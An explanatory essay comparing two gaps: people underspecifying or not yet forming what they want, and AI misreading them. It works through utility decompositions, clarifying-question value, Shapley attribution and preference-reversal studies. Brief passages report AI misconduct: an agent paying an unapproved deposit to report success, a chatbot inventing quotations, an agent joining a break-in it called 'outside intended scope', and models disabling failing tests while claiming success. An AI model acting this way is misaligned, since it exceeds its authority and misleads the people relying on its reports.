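# Whether people not knowing what they want is a larger gap than AI misreading them

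## The claim, and the steps between a want and an AI's action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Much of the field's work concerns whether a system understands what someone intends and then does it. Some people now argue that the larger problem is with the intentions themselves, because people leave out part of what they mean when they ask for things, and often they have not worked out what they mean. If they are right, some of the effort that goes into training methods might do more good if it went into helping people work out and express what they want.

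The AI systems here are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. An AI agent, usually built around such a model, plans and carries out tasks of several steps, such as creating files or acting on websites, with little or no human supervision. Developers fit these systems to people's wishes largely by training on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they rate highly. All the leading laboratories use this method, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). It appeals to developers partly because people can say which answers helped them, even though nobody can define "helpful" formally.

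### From a want to a booking

An office manager types a request to an AI agent that has access to her email and calendar: "Book a restaurant for Sam's leaving dinner on Friday. Eight of us, nothing too expensive." Her request passes through five stages, and something can be lost at each.

1. The *want* is what she would endorse after seeing the outcome and its alternatives. If she could watch several versions of Friday evening and choose, she would pick a quiet room where Sam can talk to everybody, close to the station because two guests have trains to catch.
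2. The *formed want* is the part of this that is settled in her mind when she makes the request. She has decided on the day, the number of guests and a ceiling of about £35 a head, and she knows that one guest cannot eat gluten. She has given no thought to noise or trains.
3. The *request* is the words she types. The £35 has become "nothing too expensive" and the gluten has dropped out altogether. This is *underspecification*: a request that leaves out or blurs something that matters to the outcome.
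4. The AI's reading is what the agent takes her to want. It has more than her words to go on. The *context*, meaning everything else it can know about her and the situation, includes receipts from earlier team dinners and an email in which the guest mentions gluten. The agent could also put a *clarifying question* to her before it books anything.
5. The AI's action is the booking.

*Misreading* is when the AI infers the wrong want although the request and context, or a question it could have asked, would have shown the right one. This happens if the guest arrives on Friday and finds nothing to eat because the agent didn't use the email. *Disregard* is when the AI infers the want correctly and acts against it. For example, the agent might correctly infer that she approves all spending herself, find that every suitable restaurant asks for a deposit, and pay one anyway so that it can report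 the job done. *Capability failure* is when the AI infers the want correctly and tries to meet it but lacks the skill, as when the agent picks the right restaurant but fills in the form wrongly and reserves a table for Saturday.

The blogger dynomight divides alignment along the same lines, into making AI know what people want, making it want to do that, and making it succeed. Dynomight thinks the second is the hard part, because a capable AI will easily understand human values but won't thereby have a reason to act on them. The argument concerns the long-run safety of very powerful systems rather than everyday tasks like restaurant bookings, and dynomight gives it only about a 35% chance of being correct (and a further 25% to the conclusion being right for other reasons). Still, the problem it describes is an AI disregarding what people want, which a clearer request would not fix.

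From the outside, the three failures can look alike. Commenters under the post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* disagreed about a chatbot that had invented quotations from a scanned document it could not read. One thought the quotations fit the request too well to be an innocent mistake. Another replied that a model that makes up a missing result will make up a plausible one, so it need not have been lying. According to *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, many apparent blunders come from training that has given AIs subtly wrong goals. If so, some cases that look like capability failures would be something else.

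An agent's written reasoning occasionally helps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent carried on after writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it.

### What the claim compares

The claim, as usually worded, is that the gap between what people say and what they really intend is now larger than the gap between what they intend and what the AI does. Taken literally, this counts the same loss twice. An AI receives only words and context, so any part of the intent that the words leave out and the context cannot restore is included in both gaps.

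An imagined assistant, the *ideal reader*, gets around the problem. It makes the best possible use of the request and context and acts on them faithfully. The *human-side gap* is the loss that would remain even if the ideal reader did the work, and the *AI-side gap* is the further loss when the actual AI does it instead. The hungry guest then counts toward the AI-side gap, since the email was there to read. The price ceiling mostly does too, if the old receipts point to it. The trains count toward the human-side gap unless something in the context reveals them. The claim is then that the human-side gap is larger, which assumes that both losses can be measured on one scale.

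The claim can mean two different things. In its weak form, people have a settled want but leave part of it unsaid. Programmers have faced this problem for decades. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-generated code greatly widens it. The paper also points out that only the user can say whether a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, is correct. Under the weak form, the user can do this if given the chance.

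The post *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) argues that agents now write working code from plain descriptions, so the bottleneck is knowing what to ask for. Its evidence includes a July 2025 survey of 791 professional developers by the company Fastly, in which senior developers got more value from AI coding tools than junior ones. That result fits the claim, but it would also fit if the larger gap were on the AI's side, because senior developers are presumably better at spotting and repairing bad code.

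In its strong form, the claim is that the person has no settled want to express. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) find in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that two research traditions disagree on this. Machine-learning researchers treat a user's intent as "latent but stable", something that already exists and that the system has to recover. Researchers in human-computer interaction treat it as something people construct by reflecting and comparing. For example, someone who is burnt out but hasn't realised it might ask for advice on being more productive. A system that responds with a productivity plan has acted before the person's intent is formed, which Jo and colleagues call premature execution.

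An intention can also be unfinished without being muddled. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, and that people fill in the details later as they need them.

The two forms differ in what happens when the AI asks a question. If the manager has a price in mind and left it out, "How much per head?" gets her answer. If she has no view on noise yet, "Do you mind noise?" may get a shrug, or an opinion she makes up on the spot. Jo and colleagues tried CollabLLM and Star-Gate, two methods that train models to work with a user over several turns, on realistic writing, education and advice tasks. CollabLLM frequently produced complete, polished work before the user had engaged with the intermediate decisions. Star-Gate tended to ask generic questions, some of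 them unnecessary. These trials were qualitative, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't show how common it is.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* accepts nearly all of the strong form. It argues that a single human is a mess of conflicting urges and a group is worse, so there is no unified intent for an AI to follow. Seth Herd, whose work the post discusses, replied that this is pretty much true of long-term intent, since people have few long-term intentions. He defended short-term intent, meaning that the AI follows instructions as the person meant them. The dinner example partly supports him, because "Friday" and "eight of us" are settled while the kind of evening is still open. The strong form therefore probably holds for some parts of a request and not for others. Psychologists would need to measure how much of an ordinary want is unsettled.

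### Shear, Krier and Christiano

Emmett Shear and Séb Krier discussed this question in November 2025 on the a16z Show, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shear founded the streaming company Twitch, was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI and now runs Softmax, an alignment company. Krier leads policy development on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, according to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025).

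Krier began from the ordinary view that if he instructs an AI to do X, he wants it to do X. Shear objected that nobody can hand over a goal directly. In the transcript of Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he calls an instruction "a description of a goal", which is no more a goal than a description of an apple is an apple. The listener has to turn the description back into a goal, and people do this so quickly that they don't notice the step. He illustrated it with the game in which one player writes instructions for making a peanut butter sandwich and another follows them so literally that the knife ends up jammed into the lid of an unopened jar.

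Shear uses "technical alignment" for the ability to infer a goal from such a description and then act to bring it about. He distinguishes between inferring the wrong goal, knowing the goal but giving another priority, and trying to achieve the goal but doing it badly. These correspond to misreading, disregard and capability failure. He concluded that "we're much, much worse at technical alignment" than at guessing what to tell AIs to do.

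Krier was less worried about that side. He said many things that people had expected to be difficult had proved somewhat easier since language models arrived. He doubted that people know what they want. He knows only his broad goals, such as having dinner later and doing well in his career, and he thinks that "most people don't know their goals" and discover them as they go along. Anyone who gives goals to agents should take that into account.

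Neither man offered a measurement, and they divide responsibility between person and machine differently. Shear counts all inference as the AI's job, so he considers a listener who fails to make sense of an instruction incompetent. His sandwich game is in tension with this view. He says that complete instructions are impossible to write and that listeners cope only because they already have a good model of what the speaker is likely to want. When neither the request nor the context supports the right inference, even the ideal reader fails, and that loss should be attributed to the person.

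A second mismatch is that Shear compares technical alignment with choosing good goals, for AIs and for people, which is a moral question. Someone could be excellent at choosing good goals and still have no idea what sort of restaurant they want. So his ranking goes against the spirit of the claim without quite contradicting it. He conceded a little in his reply to Krier, saying that goals people can spell out cover "a tiny percentage of human experience".

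The claim depends on the AI-side gap being small, which some people argue it is. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that "intent-alignment is basically happening" because models under more and more training pressure keep getting better at following their developers' intentions. Several commenters said this did not match their experience with models, and one described models that disable failing tests and pretend to have solved the problem.

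In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, in which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Only the motive matters, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if it believed the person wanted apples. An AI that disregards what its operator wants is misaligned, but an aligned AI can still misread the operator or lack the ability to do what the operator wants. Christiano considers the motive the urgent part. But he concedes that his definition is imprecise, and he finds "what H wants" (H is the operator) an even more problematic notion than "trying". He considers working out what it means part of the alignment problem. His remark is about an unclear concept, which may cause people little trouble in daily use, but it does mean that even a definition based on the AI's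 motives depends on an unexplained idea of what people want.

### Which intent is the real one

The argument so far depends on the phrase "real intent". Gabriel lists six things an AI could align with, and they lead to different table bookings for the leaving dinner.

| The AI aligns with | It does what | For the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Any table for eight on Friday that someone could call inexpensive |
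| Expressed intentions | the person means | At most £35 a head, with food for the guest who avoids gluten |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | The loud pizzeria where the team has eaten four times |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | A quiet room near the station |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | An early finish, because she has slept badly for weeks |
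| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | A different evening, because Friday excludes a colleague who keeps the Sabbath |

If the standard is the person's instructions, the human-side gap is close to zero by definition, because the words are the target. By that standard King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, has no complaint. If the standard is expressed intentions, the request left out the price and the gluten, though a good reader can recover both here. Gabriel thinks researchers are entirely right to put so much effort into closing this "instruction-intention gap". If the standard is informed preferences, which come closest to a want in the sense of the first stage, the request also left out the noise and the trains, which the manager could not have mentioned because she had not thought of them. The human-side gap could therefore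 be the larger one under informed preferences but not under intentions, even for the same people, requests and systems.

When people don't know what they want, an AI could infer it from their past choices, which are said to reveal their preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives reasons to distrust these revealed preferences, which may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences form when people who have had little learn to want little. Past choices can also mislead in ordinary cases, since someone who spent four evenings in the pizzeria may have gone only because nobody suggested anywhere else.

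Hindsight can distort informed preferences. If a stag party at the next table drowns out Sam's speech, the manager may say that she wanted somewhere quiet all along, and no one could check. Großmann warns that unless the intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harmful consequence can later pass as "unintended". He would judge alignment as courts judge negligence, by what people could know at the time, against a target fixed beforehand. That is hard under the strong form of the claim, because a person without a settled want has little to fix in advance. Showing the manager the alternatives along with the outcome helps somewhat, because she then has to choose the quiet room knowing that it costs £10 a head more.

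## Putting both gaps on one scale

The claim as usually worded counts some of the loss twice. It also compares the information lost when people put their intent into words with how far the result of the AI's behaviour falls short of that intent. These are different kinds of thing, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

The research literature can mix the two as well. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) defines a misunderstanding as a material difference between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate and the meaning a listener reconstructed. It allows the difference to be either a semantic distance or a task loss, which is how much worse the job turns out. These can differ greatly. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for a cheap Friday flight to Rome, and doesn't mention whether she likes window seats or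 whether she has to work that day. If yes and no are equally likely for each question, each omission leaves the agent missing one bit of information. But the wrong seat will barely bother her, while the wrong departure time may make her miss the plane.

A fair comparison measures both gaps by how much they worsen the person's outcome. It applies that measure to each missing detail and to each mistake the agent makes.

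### Four values and the losses between them

Suppose each booking the agent could make has a value, equal to how good the traveller would judge it after seeing how it turned out and what the alternatives were. Comparing the two gaps takes four averages of this value over the many occasions when she might type the same request. In all four, whoever chooses the booking knows the context.

- $V_{\text{want}}$ is the value of the best choice for someone who knows her want in full.
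- $V_{\text{formed}}$ is the value of the best choice for someone who knows only her formed want.
- $V_{\text{ideal}}$ is the value of the ideal reader's choice, made from her request.
- $V_{\text{AI}}$ is the value of what the actual AI does.

The total loss is then a sum of differences:

$$V_{\text{want}} - V_{\text{AI}} = (V_{\text{want}} - V_{\text{formed}}) + (V_{\text{formed}} - V_{\text{ideal}}) + (V_{\text{ideal}} - V_{\text{AI}})$$

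The middle values cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. The first bracket is the loss from what she has not settled. The second is the loss from what she has settled but neither said nor left anywhere in the context. These two brackets make up the human-side gap, and the third is the AI-side gap.

The AI-side gap divides again. Let $V_{\text{reading}}$ be the value of the best choice for someone who believed the AI's reading of her, scored by what she really wants. Then:

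$$V_{\text{ideal}} - V_{\text{AI}} = (V_{\text{ideal}} - V_{\text{reading}}) + (V_{\text{reading}} - V_{\text{AI}})$$

The first part is the loss from the AI misreading the person. The second is the loss from the AI not following its own reading, either because it disregards that reading or because it lacks the capability to act on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would find a flight worth 100 if it knew everything she would endorse. If it knew only her formed want, it would find one worth 85, because she hasn't thought about the last train from the airport and would mind missing it. The ideal reader's choice is worth 70. It can't tell whether she is working on Friday, but her earlier bookings show that she will usually pay more to leave after work, so it picks a more expensive evening flight. The actual AI takes "cheap" to mean the cheapest seat at any hour and picks a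 morning flight, worth 62 on average. It then lets the airline's form add a suitcase and insurance that she has no use for, which lowers the booking's value to 50.

The human-side gap is 30 points, of which 15 come from what people hadn't decided and 15 from what they hadn't said. The AI-side gap is 20 points, of which 8 come from misreading people and 12 from getting the form wrong. On these numbers, people not knowing what they want is a larger gap than AI misreading them.

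The choice of 100 for the top of the scale is arbitrary. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the standard theory of rational choice fixes a person's values only up to a change of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This doesn't affect which gap is larger, because both gaps are differences and rescaling multiplies them by the same factor. Pooling different people is harder to justify, since it assumes that a point means as much to one traveller as to another.

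*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar decomposition to separate bad decisions caused by what a chart leaves out from those caused by people misusing what it shows. It compares real people with an imagined rational agent who sees the same chart. In its example, someone decides each day whether to salt a car park. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does loses 100. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from day to day. A chart that shows only the expected low looks the same every day, so even the rational agent never salts and loses 7.96 points on average. If the chart also shows the uncertainty, the agent salts on the riskier days and the average loss falls to 5.69. The difference of 2.27 points is due to the chart, because no reader of the poorer chart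 could have avoided it.

This corresponds to the human-side gap, with a request in place of the chart and the ideal reader in place of the rational agent. Wu and colleagues also divide real people's losses into "belief loss", which comes from failing to tell different charts apart, and "optimization loss", which comes from making poor use of what one has learned. These roughly match an AI misreading a request and an AI failing to act on what it understood.

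### Which losses can be negative

Three of the four losses cannot be negative on average, provided that information is free and does no damage by itself. The statistician I. J. Good proved the underlying theorem in 1967. He showed that a rational chooser who can look at free evidence before deciding never expects to do worse by looking. In the proof that Torsell sets out, everything turns on one inequality:

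$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The index $j$ runs over the available options and $k$ over the things the chooser might learn. $f(j,k)$ is the expected value of option $j$ when the chooser has learned $k$, multiplied by the probability of learning $k$. On the left, the chooser can pick a different option for each $k$, while on the right they must pick one option for every $k$. Someone who has learned $k$ can always ignore it and choose as before, so the left side is never smaller.

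The ideal reader's choice between the two flights illustrates this. Suppose the traveller works on half of the Fridays in question.

| | She works on Friday | She has Friday off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap morning flight | 40 | 84 | 62 |
| Dearer evening flight | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| The better of the two each time | 80 | 84 | 82 |

Someone who doesn't know which kind of Friday it is does best by always choosing the evening flight, which is worth 70. If they knew, they could average 82.

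The same reasoning applies to each step in the chain. Someone who knows the want in full could always choose as if they knew only the formed part, so $V_{\text{want}}$ is at least $V_{\text{formed}}$. The traveller writes her request from her formed want, so someone who knows the formed want could also choose as if they had only the request. The AI works from the same request and context as the ideal reader, who could have adopted the AI's reading if it were the best available. This last step fails if the actual AI knows something that the ideal reader doesn't. These comparisons hold on average but not in every case, since the AI's morning flight beats the ideal reader's evening one on any Friday that she has off.

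The loss from an AI acting differently from its reading of what the person wants can be negative, even on average. Suppose the AI settles on the morning flight, worth 62, but reliably clicks the wrong row and books the evening one, worth 70. The loss is minus 8 because the two mistakes cancel out.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) measured misreading separately from failure in five language models. Each model answered factual questions and, in separate runs, picked from a short list the task each question set. In 56.4% of cases, the model picked the right task but its answer failed. In 1.4%, it picked the wrong task but its answer passed, and these cases made up 32% of all misreadings. The percentages call for some caution because, on five of the six sets of questions, a model's failure rates after correct and wrong readings differed by at most five percentage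 points. The models may not always have acted on the reading they picked.

The condition that information does no damage by itself can also fail. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on the site umsu.de, describes someone who is offered a summary of a crime novel's plot before choosing between the novel and a biography. Reading the summary would spoil the novel, so it is rational to refuse. An AI agent could do similar harm by reading the traveller's private messages to find out whether she has Friday off, and she might resent that more than a badly timed flight.

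### What a question is worth

So far the ideal reader has had to work with whatever the request and context happened to contain. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for what it would gain by asking:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h]$$

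Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question the assistant might ask, and $o$ is the user's answer. $U_u(y)$ is the value to user $u$ of an outcome $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is uncertain. The last term is the value of the best the assistant can do now. The term before it is the average value of the best it could do after hearing the answer.

Without asking anything, the ideal reader's best choice for the traveller is the evening flight, worth 70 points. If it asks "Are you working on Friday?", half the time it hears yes and books a flight worth 80, and otherwise it hears no and books one worth 84. The average is 82, so the question is worth 12 points. A question about window seats wouldn't change which flight it books, so it is worth nothing for that decision, even though the answer to either question would supply one bit.

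The formula adds a value for each missing piece of information, measured in the same units as the agent's mistakes. Pranav and colleagues aim to find the information "whose absence causes the greatest avoidable loss in user utility", and they train an assistant for image requests on that principle. Over a whole conversation, the values sum to the improvement from the best result possible with the request alone to the best result possible at the end. But a single application of the formula can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

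The alternative is to pick the question that reduces uncertainty the most. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that a question can score highly on this measure even if its answer has no bearing on the task. Yang and colleagues found this when one model could query another before sending it a message. Choosing queries for their information identified the receiving model about as often as choosing them for their effect on the message (28.5% of the time against 28.3%). But it closed only 5% of the gap in misreading between not asking and knowing the receiver for certain, while choosing queries for their effect closed 78%. The whole gap was only 0.06 percentage points, so the result supports choosing questions for their effect but doesn't show that the choice matters much.

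### Whose job is it to ask?

If the ideal reader can ask that one question about Friday, its choice scores 82 instead of 70. The traveller's message is the same as before, and the actual AI still asks nothing and makes the same booking.

| Loss in points | Ideal reader may not ask | Ideal reader may ask once |
|---|---|---|
| Not settled in her mind | 15 | 15 |
| Settled, but the ideal reader can't learn it | 15 | 3 |
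| **Human-side gap** | **30** | **18** |
| Misreading | 8 | 20 |
| Acting otherwise | 12 | 12 |
| **AI-side gap** | **20** | **32** |
| Total loss | 50 | 50 |

Twelve points have moved from her side to the AI's, reversing the ranking, so which gap is larger depends on what counts as the AI's job. Her not mentioning Friday is her own loss if the job is to do well with what people happen to say, but it is the AI's failure to ask if the job includes finding out what they left unsaid.

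Pranav and colleagues make the assistant responsible for noticing what a request leaves out, arguing that nobody can anticipate everything the assistant will need to know. They contrast this with PromptCharm, a tool that helps people improve their own image requests and so leaves them to notice what is missing. The definition of misreading also makes the assistant responsible, since it covers questions the AI could have asked. Under that definition, the right-hand column is the correct one. The left-hand column assumes an ideal reader who has only the request and context. Any comparison of the two gaps therefore has to state how many questions the ideal reader may ask.

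It also has to state how much of a burden the questions are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract the user's effort in reading and answering a question from the benefit of asking it, and their assistant asks only if the result is better than acting at once. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh the expected gain against the user's mental effort, and flight booking is one of their test cases. If answering costs the traveller $c$ points, the ideal reader ends up with $82 - c$. The human-side gap is then $18 + c$ and the AI-side gap $32 - c$, and they tie at 25 when $c$ is 7. For the same flight, the AI-side gap is larger if the traveller finds questions only slightly annoying, but the human-side gap is again larger if the traveller is busy enough to lose more than 7 points by answering.

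An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. When corrections were easy, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often estimated that asking first would be no better than acting and being corrected. A ticket that the traveller can cancel for free may be such a case. An ideal reader that could also act first would get yet another score.

The reversal in the table comes only from dividing the same loss differently between the two gaps, since the traveller still loses 50 points. If the actual AI instead started asking about Friday and used the answer properly, but still got the form wrong, its booking would be worth 70 and the AI-side gap would shrink to 12. If we ignore the effort of answering, the human-side gap of 18 would then be larger, and this time the traveller would be better off.

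Nobody has an ideal reader to test, so experiments must use actual models, which differ in how much they gain from asking questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and lets AI agents ask for them. On a set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from asking and stayed at 79%, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and reached 91%. A researcher who tested only Sonnet would conclude that questions could not recover any of the missing details. GPT-5.2's result suggests that Sonnet failed to ask the right questions or to use the answers. Both are older models, but any experiment that uses actual models has this problem.

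### The order of repairs

The decomposition first replaces the actual AI with the ideal reader, which raises the booking's score from 50 to 70, and then supplies the rest of the want, which raises it from 70 to 100. These steps could just as well be reversed. Suppose the traveller first gives the actual AI a page setting out everything she would endorse, but the AI loses track of it halfway through and books a flight that scores 60. Her side of the problem now appears to account for 10 points and the AI's for 40.

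| | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the AI first | 30 | 20 |
| Repair what it knows of her want first | 10 | 40 |
| Average of the two orders | 20 | 30 |

Both orders account for all 50 points, but they divide the points differently because the faults interact. A full description of what someone wants helps a reader much more if the reader can use it.

Economists have the same problem when they divide a change among several causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, point out that the result often depends on the order in which the analyst removes the causes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about two runs of a forecast. Replacing the inputs in any order splits the total difference exactly, but the split can change with the order.

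The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which is the average of what each repair adds across every possible order of repairs, as in the table's last row. Three faults have six possible orders, and five have 120. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses the method on 700 software tasks with missing information to see which kinds matter most to an agent's success. Details of the error mattered most, ahead of implementation details and the computer's set-up. But the study divides the credit only among things the request left out, and doesn't weigh them against the agent's own faults.

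Averaging removes the dependence on order, but it is a convention. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes the Shapley value as one member of a family in which the orders can have different weights. Equal weights follow from symmetry, the requirement to treat all contributors alike. Someone who thinks an assistant should first do its best with what it has been told might put all the weight on the order that repairs the AI first, which returns the original 30 and 20.

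The average also requires measuring how well the actual AI does when it knows exactly what the person wants, which the two gaps don't require. If the AI followed the traveller's page perfectly and got only the form wrong, the flight would be worth 88 instead of 60. Her side would then count for 38 points in one order and 30 in the other, an average of 34, and the AI's average would be 16.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, took this kind of measurement with robots. They gave the same 120 tasks to a robot-control model called π0.5 in different wordings. The robot succeeded 22.8% of the time when the instruction gave only the purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour, and 38.0% of the time when it spelled out every action, object and destination. Xu and Wu call this 15.2-point difference an information gap, and it is on the same scale as the failures that remained.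 But they changed only the instruction, not the robot. A person watching the table could probably have worked out much of what the short instruction left open, so the human-side gap, which assumes an ideal reader, could be well under 15 points. One way to estimate it would be to have people steer the robot arm from the short instructions.

### If there is no fact about what she would endorse

Every number so far depends on the traveller judging each booking in one particular way once she has seen the alternatives. But she may insist on landing by ten if the airline's page puts the last train at the top, and happily take the midnight flight and a taxi if it puts the saving there. If neither choice reflects what she wants better than the other, no single flight is worth 100, and the loss from what she has not settled has no definite size. Some psychologists think people often make up such preferences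 on the spot.

The signs depend on Good's theorem, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that this theorem also fails for people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. Wu and colleagues exclude studies in which no correct response can be defined, such as those that ask people how a chart makes them feel. Pranav and colleagues avoided the problem by giving people a fixed picture to reproduce, and they acknowledge that what people want in ordinary use may be uncertain or still changing.

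A researcher could score the bookings under each way of presenting the choice and report a range. If the human-side gap were larger under all of them, the claim would hold even if the person had no single true want. If the ranking changed with the presentation, the question of which gap is larger would have no answer. In the flight example with no questions allowed, 15 of the 30 points on the human side come from what she hasn't settled, which is the part this objection affects most. Without those points, the human side falls to 15, below the AI's 20.

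## Wants that are not settled when people ask

The strong form of the claim is that part of what people want does not exist yet when they ask for it. Psychologists and economists studied this possibility long before language models existed, mostly by asking people about the same preference in two ways. Someone with a settled preference should give consistent answers. If the answers disagree in a regular pattern, the person probably worked out at least one of them on the spot.

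### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Those answers contradict each other if both come from one settled view of what each bet is worth.

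In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a risky one in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. All the bets were imaginary. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the risky one. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences just as strongly when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two agreed.

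The students chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Careless mistakes could produce some reversals. But if the students had a stable ranking of the bets and only made mistakes in reporting it, the two kinds of reversal would have been about equally common, given their overall answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to people handling the two questions differently. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds. One participant said that his view of the risky bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". A smaller change to the question also affected the results. A second group of 66 students named the highest price they would pay instead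 of the lowest they would accept, and 51% of their safe choices ended in a reversal, compared with 83% in the first group.

The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played for real winnings of up to $8, after long individual instructions and three rounds of answers with reminders of what they had said before. Eleven still reversed at least once, and the experimenters then tried to talk them out of it. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safe bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the risky one at 550. By his own answers, he should be willing to buy the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one, which he prefers, and sell that back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six of the eleven students changed an answer after a little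 persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about this trick. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Gamblers reverse too. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics, but the reversals survived all their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount. With real money at stake, people who chose the safe bet priced the risky one higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% without it. Other economists have since questioned whether this comparison shows that incentives made the reversals stronger.

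Plott (1996) later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, first answers in an unfamiliar setting are partly impulsive, and feedback and incentives bring them into line with what the person really prefers. Some evidence supports this. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets. According to Collins and James, these made reversals less common. In another set of auctions, the opening prices showed the usual reversals, but by the closing prices the reversals were significantly smaller in dollars.

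Slovic drew the opposite conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often build a preference while answering a question, and that the way the question is asked affects the preference. Both views accept that answers can become more consistent with practice, but they differ on whether people who practise under different conditions would end up with the same preferences.

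### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, and a random device could make either answer binding. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth would pay up to $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth would pay up to $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. "Coherent arbitrariness" means that the first price is largely arbitrary but later ones are consistent with it.

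The anchoring result has not replicated well. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in a laboratory, using numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers, and most of the effect disappeared.

| Average price for a cordless keyboard | People | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
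|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, most they would pay | 55 | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, least they would accept | 79 | $38.85 | $47.28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, most they would pay | 78 | $30.70 | $28.31 |

In the original study, the correlations between the number and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. In the first replication they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and in the second they were all close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried the procedure with lotteries and found no effect. They used different students and some different products, and concede that these changes might explain the difference. But if the effect depends on details like these, it is a poor guide to ordinary requests.

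Anchoring, the general tendency for an earlier number to pull a later judgement towards it, is much better established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations across 2,601 measured effects, which is large and remains so after allowing for unpublished studies. But the classic experiments asked for facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People who guess badly at that don't know a fact about the world, which is different from not knowing what they want. Replications with product prices have had inconsistent results.

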